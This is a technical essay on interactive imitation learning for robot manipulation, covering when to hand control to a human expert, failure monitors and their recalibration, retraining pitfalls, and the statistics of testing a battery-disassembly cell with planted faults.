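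Ordinary demonstrations contain few recoveries. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) introduced DAgger (dataset aggregation) to supply the missing examples. A policy trained on demonstrations attempts the task, and an expert gives the right action for each state the policy reaches. A new policy is then trained on the earlier data and these examples together. After several rounds, the procedure keeps the policy that did best in validation, which may not be the last one.

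If a cloned policy errs with probability ε in the states the demonstrator visits, its expected extra cost over T steps can reach T²ε. DAgger's bound grows like uTε, where ε now measures errors in the states the policy itself reaches, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the expert acts from then on. With T = 20 and ε = 1%, T²ε is 4 and uTε is 0.2u. When a screwdriver bit slips off an undamaged screw, u is small because an expert can quickly recover. An expert can't undo a cracked lid, so u could be as high as 20, and DAgger's advantage would disappear.

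In the original method, the expert may have to supply actions while the policy is in control. In *HG-DAgger*, Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) pointed out that this can be unsafe and that people give worse corrections when the machine does not respond to them. In their human-gated version, a person watches, decides when to intervene and then has full control. In a robot-gated version, a monitor triggers the call to the person, who can do other work until then.

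Two earlier systems differ in who decides when a person should step in. In Sirius, described in *Robot Learning on the Job* (Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues, 2022), a person watched the robot throughout and intervened when needed. Training gave extra weight to these interventions and less to the robot's actions just before them. *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) had the robot call for help when a state was new or success looked unlikely. It set the thresholds for calling based on a limit on how often the robot could ask. That limit reflects the technician's availability and doesn't account for the cost of a damaged unit.

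### Timing a takeover for its training value

A recording that starts too early consists mostly of steps the policy already performs well, while one that starts too late may show how to recover from a mistake but not how to avoid it. *TimelyDAgger* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a robot-gated method built around this trade-off.

Its score comes from inside a vision-language-action policy. One part of the policy interprets the images and the instruction, then passes a list of numbers, z, to the part that generates movements. From the demonstrations, the system computes the average list μ and the main directions in which the lists vary. If P is the projection onto those directions, the score is

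s = ‖(I − P)(z − μ)‖.

The score measures how much of the new list lies outside the familiar directions. If all the familiar lists lay on a flat sheet, the score would be the new list's height above it. The first threshold is a high percentile of the peak scores from successful runs.

After an alarm, the expert finishes the run, and the system examines the expert's first few actions. If they undo the robot's last movement, it treats the alarm as late and lowers the threshold. If they do not, and the policy would have moved in nearly the same way as the expert, it treats the alarm as early and raises the threshold. The update is

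γ_new = γ × e^(−βy),

where y is 1 for a late alarm, −1 for an early one and 0 otherwise. With a threshold γ of 8 and a step size β of 0.1, a late alarm lowers the threshold to 7.2 and an early one raises it to 8.8.

Zhao and colleagues tested 15 combinations of task and policy in simulation, using 11 tasks and three kinds of policy. Each policy was trained under narrow conditions and then tested on objects that had been moved, turned or replaced. Every method received the same number of expert actions. TimelyDAgger detected failures best in 13 of the 15 combinations and gave the highest success after retraining in a different set of 13.

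| How the corrections were collected | Success after retraining, averaged over the 15 settings |
|---|---|
| Complete demonstrations | 49% |
| Takeover triggered by failure, in place of a watching person | 47% |
| Diff-DAgger, which uses the policy's own uncertainty | 52% |
| TimelyDAgger | 70% |

A program played the expert in these simulations, and no people took part. The researchers assumed that the program could finish the task from any takeover state. The rule in the second row took effect only after a failure, whereas an attentive person might anticipate one, so the table doesn't show that the method beats human judgement.

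In a separate test, the robot had to open a drawer and grasp an object lying at an unfamiliar angle. The team tried six fixed takeover times, again with equal amounts of expert data. Success after retraining rose from 42% with immediate takeover to 78% with takeover at step 80. TimelyDAgger's adjustment rule reached 66% on what appears to be the same task, so it did not produce the best timing.

When a physical robot plugged in a cable, TimelyDAgger had the highest success rate at both new positions of the socket board. However, these results are weak evidence for the size of the benefit, because they come from "selected sequences" of 30 consecutive trials per method and Zhao and colleagues do not explain the selection.

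### Stopping for safety and stopping for data

Waiting until step 80 did no harm in the simulation, but on unit C each extra millimetre of commanded lift adds 5 N to the pull on the glued lid. The best time for training data may therefore be later than the safest time to stop.

TimelyDAgger's adjustment could make this worse. Suppose the monitor calls the technician as the gripper closes on the lid, and the technician starts with a gentle lift, as the policy would have done. Because the two actions match, the system raises the threshold. Ten such calls with β at 0.1 would raise it from 8 to about 22. Because one threshold covers the whole task, early calls during unscrewing would also delay the alarm during the lift. Only runs with a takeover change the threshold, so once it is too high for any alarm to sound, missed failures cannot bring it back down.

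A factory can avoid the conflict by deciding separately when the arm stops and where the training example starts. The cost of damage should determine when the arm stops, and engineers should not move that limit to get better training data. They can choose where the example starts afterwards, by cutting the opening stretch in which the policy would have done the same as the technician. This takes some of the technician's time but damages no lids. The shortened recording may be slightly less useful than one from a late takeover, because it starts from a state the technician reached, not one the policy reached. If an alarm came late but no harm was done, moving the arm back first, as ARMADA does, lets the demonstration begin before the mistake. Deliberately late takeovers should be limited to scrap units.

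### An alarm based on progress

*Reward-DAgger* (Li, Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2026) takes its alarm signal from outside the policy. A separate model, Robometer-4B, uses the camera images and the written instruction to estimate how much of the task is complete, from 0 to 1. A sudden fall in this estimate suggests a dropped object, and a long plateau suggests the robot is stuck.

The method measures the trend with Spearman's rank correlation between progress and time, which is 1 if progress rises at every step and −1 if it falls at every step. The alarm sounds if the correlation over the last 75 steps is below −0.9 and progress has dropped by at least 0.05. It also sounds if the correlation over the last 225 steps is below zero.

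Detecting failures more accurately requires a later alarm. The team tried many settings on 150 runs of each of four simulated tasks. The table gives the earliest average alarm in failed runs, as a share of the time limit, for three levels of balanced accuracy. A missed failure counts as an alarm at the time limit.

| Simulated task | At least 80% accurate | At least 90% | At least 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
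| Task 0 | 18% | 22% | 39% |
| Task 1 | 20% | 26% | 30% |
| Task 4 | 21% | 28% | 38% |
| Task 6 | 22% | 35% | 45% |

The run-length effect described earlier may have somewhat inflated the accuracies. The delay is also long for disassembly, because at 20 steps a second the plateau check needs 11 seconds of data before it can raise an alarm. That is acceptable for a bit spinning in a worn screw head, but the glued lid allows only 0.3 seconds. Li and colleagues warn that the method reacts only after signs of failure appear, which limits its use where the risk is high or recovery is difficult.

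The learning experiments used the same settings for all eight tasks, four simulated and four physical. In simulation, where another policy acted as the expert, unassisted success rose on all four. On the physical robot, people supplied the corrections, and the team tested each policy in 20 runs.

| Physical task | Before | Reward-DAgger | ThriftyDAgger | Diff-DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking a block | 65% | 80% | 55% | 70% |
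| Putting a marker in a cup | 20% | 40% | 25% | 40% |
| Moving bread from a toaster to a bowl | 35% | 45% | 50% | 30% |
| Emptying a basket | 75% | 90% | 80% | 80% |

The last three columns show success rates after two rounds of retraining. Each run counts for five percentage points, so several of the gaps between methods are a difference of one or two runs.

The team also measured return on human effort:

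(share of runs that succeed with help available) / (1 + share of runs in which the expert steps in).

Reward-DAgger had the highest value in nine of 12 comparisons on the physical robot. These values include rescues that nobody carried out, because a person judged whether an expert could still have rescued the run when the alarm sounded.

This measure is a poor target for a factory. A robot that never calls and succeeds in 60% of runs scores 0.60, while one that always calls and always succeeds scores 0.50. Yet if a pierced battery costs 1,000 times as much as a call, the second robot is far cheaper to run.

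### What retraining can undo

Training only on the new corrections can destroy skills the policy already had. *RECALL* (Karli and Fitzgerald, 2026) started with a policy that succeeded in 59.8% of runs across ten simulated tasks, and collected recoveries on five of those tasks.

| Training data | All ten tasks | The five tasks with recoveries | The other five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recoveries only | 28.4% | 0.4% | 56.4% |
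| Recoveries and the old data | 72.4% | 49.2% | 95.6% |

Training on recoveries alone nearly eliminated success on the tasks they were meant to improve, probably in part because the recordings began mid-task and covered few situations. Much smaller training steps prevented most of the forgetting but raised overall success only to 62.8%. Training on complete demonstrations can also cause forgetting. In *Fine-Tuning VLAs with Self-Demonstrated Generative Control for Multi-Task Manipulation* (2026), training on new tasks cut success on earlier ones from 90.8% to 16.6%. A battery robot retrained on 20 glued lids could forget how to lift an ordinary one, so the training data must keep plenty of ordinary units.

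Corrections can also teach bad habits. *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) studied eight people supervising a simulated robot on three tasks. They tended to step in once progress had stalled, and their corrections were worse than ordinary demonstrations. Some corrections used a different strategy from the policy's, such as grasping an object from the other side. The operator's skill also matters. *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025) compared a skilled and an unskilled operator on one task. Policies trained by HG-DAgger averaged 63% success after an hour, but the lower confidence bound fell as low as 40%.

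On unit C, a technician might free the lid with a hard 35 N pull after feeling one side give way. The recording contains the pull but not the reason it was safe, so the policy could learn to pull hard on any stuck lid. Weighting interventions more heavily, as Sirius does, would make this more likely. Someone who knows the product should therefore mark each correction as a method to copy or a one-off workaround. Workarounds can still help test the monitor, but they should stay out of the policy's training data.

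### Recalibrating the monitor

A monitor that reads the policy's internal features can stop working when those features change. Jadhav, Beriwala and colleagues (2026), in *Streaming Failure Forecasting*, measured this on 434 recorded runs of four policies on physical arms. They used ROC-AUC, for which chance is 50%, and compared only runs of the same task. An unchanged monitor scored 62% on its original task and 54% after a switch to another task and policy version. Because the task and the policy version changed together, a policy update on the same task may do less harm.

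Moving the threshold cannot fix this, so Jadhav and colleagues refitted the monitor's last layer after every run, using only whether the run had succeeded. This raised the figure after the switch to 66%. In the first ten runs after a switch, however, the refitted monitor was no better than the old one, at 53%. By runs 21 to 30 it had reached 71%. A factory that relied on this method alone would have a nearly useless alarm when the new policy was least proven.

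The method also needs to know how every run would have ended, which a technician's takeover hides. Interventions can distort the failure records too. In simulated tests reported in *Learning from Runtime Feedback through Failure-Bank Self-Evolution for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Cui, Liu and colleagues, 2026), protective software corrected the robot's movements during data collection, and these corrections caused 88.9% of the recorded failures.

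As the policy improves, failures become too rare to train a new detector quickly. In *ActProbe* (2026), engineers retrain the detector at every policy update and keep 200 runs of the original policy in the data to supply enough failures. The updated policy may fail in ways those runs don't show.

Reward-DAgger does not need to retrain its progress model when the policy changes, because the model does not use the policy's internal features. A retrained policy can still change the error rates. If it pauses longer over each screw, for example, the plateau check may raise more false alarms, so engineers should test the check with the new policy.

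### Why fewer calls can mislead

Suppose an update halves the calls on the battery line. For every 1,000 units, two very different changes could produce the same drop:

| | Before the update | The policy improved | The monitor got worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units that would fail without help | 20 | 10 | 20 |
| Failures with an alarm | 18 | 9 | 9 |
| False alarms | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| Total calls | 68 | 34 | 34 |
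| Missed failures | 2 | 1 | 11 |

We can tell the last two columns apart by inspecting units that raised no alarm, but not by counting calls. *Recova* (2026) reports both kinds of figure for a robot learning to draw a mahjong tile. Over four rounds of corrections, human takeovers fell from seven of eight attempts to none of seven. The policy completed six of those last seven attempts on its own, up from one of eight, so most of the drop in takeovers reflects real skill.

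A system that relaxes its own alarm as calls decline is riskier. *Multi-Task Interactive Robot Fleet Learning with Visual World Models* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a monitor that allows greater departures from familiar images as people intervene less. It also adds images from each round of work to its store of familiar ones. After the first round, people step in only when the monitor asks, so a failure it misses looks like successful independent work and loosens the limit further. Robots and people together still succeeded in more than 95% of runs, but the test covered only three rounds, and a factory would run such a loop for years.

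### Releasing an update

Some companies want corrections to take effect at once. Evertiq's *Reimagine Robotics goes public with robots that ‘learn on the job’* (2026) describes robots that workers can correct on the spot, including a three-robot cell that takes apart hard drives. The article is based on a media release and doesn't describe how the company checks a correction before the robot uses it. Corrections to robots working near a battery should wait for a scheduled release.

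Cui and colleagues built a simple automatic check that accepts an updated policy only if its error on held-out data and the change in its movements both stay within fixed limits. Otherwise, the system keeps the former policy. The check did not prevent every setback. With one of the two policies they tested, average success rose from 47.5% to 54.4%, but success at picking up an onion fell from 28% to 24%. In a separate test of five successive updates, success peaked after the second.

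The battery cell therefore needs a check for each kind of case as well as for the average. Engineers would first remove workarounds from the new corrections and train on the rest together with the old data. They would then replay recordings of earlier units, including ones like A to D, through the new policy and its monitor. The replay shows whether the alarm would still sound on the old glued lid, and how early. It cannot show what the new policy would do next, because the recorded images no longer apply once the policy would have moved the arm differently. Engineers have to test that on the real robot with prepared units.

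Setting the monitor's threshold requires fresh successful runs by the new policy, at least 19 to limit false alarms to 5%. Force limits and safety functions should stay outside the update so that retraining cannot loosen them.

The new version would start in one cell, with a technician watching, while the other cells keep the old version. The policy, monitor and threshold should share one version number, because nobody has tested the old policy with the new monitor. The factory should decide in advance which events should trigger a return to the old version, such as one pierced battery or a missed failure of a kind the old version caught. The switch should happen between units, and someone who isn't judged on output should have the authority to order it.

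## Testing whether the robot calls when it should

Engineers can test whether the robot calls when it should by mixing units with deliberate defects in with ordinary ones and recording what happens to each.

Airports test baggage screeners in much the same way. Software inserts stored images of guns, knives and bombs into X-rays of real bags, and auditors try to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed four years of both tests at one European airport, with about 1.2 million inserted images and 1,184 attempts with real items. Similarly, suppliers to the car industry must test error-proofing devices with real or simulated failures, under the clause quoted in *IATF16949:2016 {10.2.4} Error-proofing* (2024).

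### Planted faults in the battery cell

Suppose the engineers plant about 3% of the 250 units in each shift, close to the 2.9% of bags that received an inserted image at the airport. That is about seven units a shift. A quality engineer keeps some fault types away from everyone who develops the policy or the monitor:

| Kind of unit | Available during development | Kept for the test |
|---|---|---|
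| Substituted screw | Two common head types | A security screw |
| Glued lid | Hard glue around the rim | Soft sealant, double-sided tape, glue at one corner |
| Missing part | One screw missing | Battery missing |
| Harmless change | A new label | A lid of another colour |

The harmless changes test for false alarms, so the robot should complete those units without calling.

*Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) applies the same separation to tasks. In simulation, it uses seven tasks for all tuning and three others for the final test, and repeats this with three random splits. *ReAP* (2026) also holds back three tasks, but sets the alarm thresholds on runs of those tasks. This makes its test easier than the problem a factory faces, because a monitor can't be tuned to a fault that hasn't been seen yet.

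A fault type is no longer a fair test once engineers have seen the result and changed something in response, so they need to keep new types in reserve. The test can also leak into the training data, because the cell records what technicians do on planted units and the next policy will train on those recordings unless someone removes them.

Technicians should know that planted units exist, but not which ones they are. Each unit should carry a dummy battery of the right size and weight, wrapped in film that marks under pressure, so that a mistake endangers nobody but still leaves a visible mark. Someone outside the shift should keep the list, check that each fault is present and retrieve the unit afterwards. If the glue holding a lid has not set, for example, the lid could lift normally and the robot would wrongly appear to have missed a failure.

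Bainbridge's warning about artificially raising the failure rate applies less here than to staged robot faults, because the robot is right to call about a planted fault. But adding seven planted faults a shift to the five real failures in the earlier example more than doubles the total. People overlook rare targets more often than common ones, so technicians will probably spot faults more reliably during the test than in normal production.

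Planted faults may also be too easy to spot. Screeners at the airport caught 79% of the real items and a higher share of the inserted images. Buser and colleagues suggest that some images were unrealistic and that screeners may have learned to recognise others. A disassembly line could have the same problem if one person prepares every glued lid or if the same units are reused. Replaying recorded faults on a technician's screen is cheaper, but like the inserted images, it tests only the person looking at the screen.

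The results should not determine anyone's pay. Buser and colleagues found that it took an average of 214 inserted images to score an individual reliably enough for the score to have consequences. A technician who handled all seven planted units in every shift would need about 30 shifts to reach that number.

### What to measure

| Measure | How to count it |
|---|---|
| Missed failures | Separate totals for screws left in, broken lids and damaged batteries |
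| False alarms | Calls per shift about units that needed no help |
| Time to spare | From the moment the arm stops to the moment damage would have begun |
| Correct resolution | Share of calls after which an inspector finds the work complete and the unit undamaged |
| Output | Finished, undamaged units per shift |

Time to spare has to be measured separately because the usual detection rate doesn't include it. Agia, for example, counts a detection if the alarm sounds at any point in a failed run and reports the timing separately, so an alarm after the lid cracks counts the same as one before. On unit C, a stop at 15 N leaves a margin of 25 N before the plastic cracks, which is 5 mm of commanded lift or a quarter of a second. Engineers have to find the cracking force beforehand on scrap lids, because a successful stop leaves the lid whole.

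An alarm that sounds before a failure begins should not count as detecting it. A monitor that raises false alarms on 8.7% of good units will also stop for about 8.7% of units with glued lids, even if it cannot detect glue. Engineers therefore need to know when each failure began. In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) use either the last time the robot drops the object or the time by which a fixed share of successful runs had reached the stage that the failed run never reaches, whichever is earlier. If the alarm sounds during the third screw of a unit with a glued lid, the failure has not yet begun, so the alarm is false and engineers should run the unit again.

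The log should also record what stopped the arm. The force limit may halt the pull on a glued lid before the monitor reacts, leaving the unit undamaged even if the monitor cannot detect glue. The software vendor EASE (2024) describes the same difficulty with a machine with 12 error-proofing sensors, where a failed test does not show which sensor is at fault. A timer should run beside the monitor for comparison, because a clock did as well as several published monitors in the audit by Li and colleagues.

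### How an average hides missed failures

Accuracy, the share of all runs that a monitor classifies correctly, can seem good even when the monitor misses most failures. In Agia's box-closing simulation, one monitor caught only 26% of failures but raised no alarm in 96% of successful runs. Because about two thirds of the runs succeeded, its accuracy was 72%. On a battery line where 2% of units fail, the same two rates would give an accuracy of about 95%, which is lower than the 98% that a monitor would reach by never raising an alarm.

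Balanced accuracy isn't skewed by how rare failures are, but it still combines missed failures and unnecessary calls, which have different consequences. Suppose one monitor catches every failure but stops for 40% of good units, while another catches 60% of failures and never stops for a good unit. Both have a balanced accuracy of 80%. In 1,000 units with 20 failures, the first makes 392 unnecessary calls and the second misses eight failures.

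Averaging over fault types is similarly misleading. If the robot detects 267 of 270 substituted screws and 9 of 30 glued lids, its overall detection rate is 92%, although it misses 70% of the glued lids. The results should therefore give a separate detection rate for each fault type.

### How many faults the test needs

If the true miss rate is p and the faults are independent, the chance of getting through n faults without a miss is (1 − p)^n. The largest p that is still compatible with such a result at 95% confidence is

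p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

With no misses in 30 planted faults, the true miss rate could still be 9.5%. Showing that it is below 1% takes 299 faults without a miss. Allowing a miss or two makes the test longer:

| Miss rate to rule out | Faults needed with no misses | With one miss | With two misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

These are one-sided limits. *Physical AI* uses a two-sided limit, which gives a success rate of at least 83.2% for 20 successes in 20 trials. The one-sided limit would be 86.1%. Sentinel caught all ten failures on the physical robot, but its true miss rate could still be as high as 26% by the one-sided limit.

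A good system can easily fail the long test. If its true miss rate is 0.5%, half the permitted rate, it has only a 22% chance of getting through 299 faults without a miss. Engineers should therefore decide before the test how many misses they will accept. If they keep adding planted units after a miss until the result is acceptable, the 95% confidence level no longer holds.

Only some faults justify testing 299 units. For a screw that stays in undamaged, ruling out a 10% miss rate may be enough. But suppose one unit in 1,000 has a fault that could end in a pierced battery. A line that handles 62,500 units a year would receive about 62 such units. The robot would miss about six of them a year at a miss rate of 9.5%, and fewer than one at 1%. At seven planted units a shift, the 299-unit test takes 43 shifts, and the policy, monitor and threshold have to stay the same throughout.

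Robot research rarely works on this scale. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey of robot hands, covers 89 papers with experiments on physical robots, and 19 of them omit the number of trials. Among those that give a number for each condition, ten is the most common. According to the survey, two methods tested in 20 trials each are not statistically distinguishable if their success rates differ by 20 percentage points. It recommends the procedure in *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024), which includes writing the success criteria before the runs and having someone else score the runs.

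Comparing a new version with the old one can take fewer trials. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, developed a test that engineers may stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. A running total starts at 1. After each pair of runs, one by each version, it is multiplied by

1 + ξ(r_new − r_old),

where r is a score from 0 to 1 and ξ sets the size of the step. If the new version is no better, the total has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, so engineers can stop and accept the new version when it does. With ξ fixed at 0.5, each fault that only the new version handles multiplies the total by 1.5, and eight of these in a row are enough. The published method adjusts ξ as results arrive, and it needed up to 70% fewer runs than tests of fixed size.

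Snyder and colleagues also found that scoring with partial credit separates policies faster than scoring only pass or fail. In the battery cell, however, any run with serious damage should score zero, because removing seven screws does not make up for piercing a battery.

### Why one glue says little about another

Sixty lids stuck down with the same glue on the same afternoon are closer to one fault repeated 60 times than to 60 different faults. A monitor that detects stuck lids by their lack of movement could catch every hard-glued lid and miss every soft-glued one, because soft glue lets a lid creep upwards.

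Suppose the engineers test five glues on 60 units each and the robot misses none of the 300. By the formula above, the miss rate is below 1%. But if the monitor gives the same result for every unit with a given glue, the test has sampled only five glues. With n = 5, the upper limit from the formula is 45% of glue types missed. Even that limit assumes that the five are a random sample of the glues on returned products.

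*Learning Dexterous Manipulation* treats unfamiliar objects in the same way. It calls for 93 different objects to estimate a success rate on new objects to within 10 percentage points, and more runs with the same few objects can't replace them. A factory is unlikely to find 93 glues, but it can choose a handful that differ in ways that change the force curve, such as hard or soft glue on the full rim or a single corner, and report each separately. The force limit matters even more here because it doesn't depend on recognising the glue.

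Software can help choose planted changes that a camera can see. *Predictive Red Teaming* (2025) uses an image-editing model to alter lighting, backgrounds and object positions in a robot's pictures, then predicts which changes would make the policy perform worse. This could identify lamps and labels likely to cause trouble without running the robot under those conditions, but it could not do the same for hidden glue, which doesn't show in the pictures.

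### Testing the whole chain

A detected fault can still end badly. Suppose the robot detects 95% of faults, 98% of those stops come in time, and technicians resolve 95% of those cases correctly. The share that ends well is

0.95 × 0.98 × 0.95 = 0.884,

or about 88%. Out of 1,000 faults, the robot misses 50, stops too late for 19, and hands over about 47 that the technician gets wrong. Raising detection to 99% would bring the total to 92%. So would raising correct resolution to 99%, which might need only better case records and some training.

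*RoboMonitor* (2026) reports such a chain for a physical robot that packs reels, with programmed recoveries in place of a technician. The monitor detected 15 of 18 failures and the robot recovered from 13 of those, or 72% of all failures. With only 18 failures, the 95% interval for that rate is roughly 49% to 88%. The robot completed 35 of 40 trials, or 87.5%. This rate is higher because it includes trials in which nothing went wrong.

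Multiplying results from separate tests can give too high a figure, because a technician who is waiting for the next test case answers at once. With eight robots to one technician, as in the earlier example, calls waited 3.3 minutes on average, which may be too long when a battery is heating up. The planted units should therefore arrive during ordinary shifts with the usual staffing, and each case should stay open until the robot has resumed work and someone has inspected the unit.

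### Trial runs with a person watching

Planted faults cover only failures that somebody thought of. Before the cell works unattended, a person can watch it process ordinary returned units, note failures that nobody planned for, and stop the arm if the monitor misses one. Watching for two shifts, or 500 units, gives a 92% chance of seeing at least one case of a fault that occurs in one unit in 200, but only about a 10% chance for a fault that occurs in one in 5,000.

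Waiting for natural failures takes a long time. If 2% of units fail, seeing 299 failures takes about 15,000 units, or 480 hours of watching over 60 shifts. Research groups also spend many hours on evaluation. According to *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, comparing one general-purpose policy with its rivals took more than 2,500 runs and over 100 hours of human labour. An automated test station later completed about 850 runs in 24 hours with only three interventions, but on tasks that it could reset by itself, whereas a person has to reassemble a disassembled device and glue its lid back down.

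The watcher also affects the result. Attention tends to fade after about half an hour, and a nervous watcher may stop the arm before the monitor can raise an alarm, so nobody knows whether the robot would have called. Suppose that in 40 failures the robot calls 30 times, misses two, and the watcher steps in first on the other eight. The detection rate is between 75% and 95%, and the engineers should report both ends. Leaving out the eight cases would give 94%, which is too high if the watcher steps in mainly when the monitor is slow. Dummy batteries and scrap units reduce the problem because the watcher can wait with less risk of harm.

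*A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025) used blind, randomised trials to compare policies. The watcher in the battery cell should likewise not see the monitor's score or know which version is running.

### Checking units that raised no alarm

Once the cell is in production, the failures that the robot missed are among the units that nobody inspected. Hospitals have the same problem with software that searches patient records for a rare condition. *Design-Based Validation Method of EHR Algorithms to Address Partial Verification Bias* (Tang, Blasingame and colleagues, 2026) recommends checking every case that the software flags and a simple random sample of the rest.

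Suppose the line handles 5,000 units in a month. The robot calls for 500, of which 90 really needed help, and inspectors check 300 of the 4,500 silent units. If they find one failure, each inspected unit stands for 15, so the estimate is 15 missed failures. The detection rate is then

90/(90 + 15) = 86%.

One failure is weak evidence, though. At 95% confidence, there could be as many as 68 missed failures, which would put the detection rate at 57%. Several months of samples would narrow the range, as long as the policy and monitor stay the same.

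Without the weights, the monitor in this example appears to detect 99% of failures, because the inspected units contain 90 detected failures and only one missed failure. Tang and colleagues call this partial verification bias. It arises because the inspected units come from every run that raised an alarm but from only a small share of the silent runs. Inspecting whichever units from silent runs are most convenient is worse, because no weight can correct for an unknown selection method.

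Inspectors also need evidence other than the robot's own record of success. Bedi (2026), in *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?*, simulated runs that the robot logged as successes and checked them against the true outcome. In a peg-insertion task, a detector using only joint movements found 65% of the false successes, and one using a picture of the final state found 94%. The simulated joint sensors had no noise, so a detector using real ones would probably find fewer. On the battery line, someone should count the screws and examine the battery and housing for damage.

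Most units in a purely random sample are good. Tang and colleagues tested a second stage that samples more heavily where a pilot sample suggests misses are concentrated. This made the estimates more precise when misses were concentrated, but helped little when the risk signal was weak. The factory could sample extra units from a new supplier, or extra runs with scores near the threshold, and weight each group to account for its sampling rate. It should also keep sampling low-scoring runs, because a monitor may give an ordinary score to a run with a fault it cannot detect.
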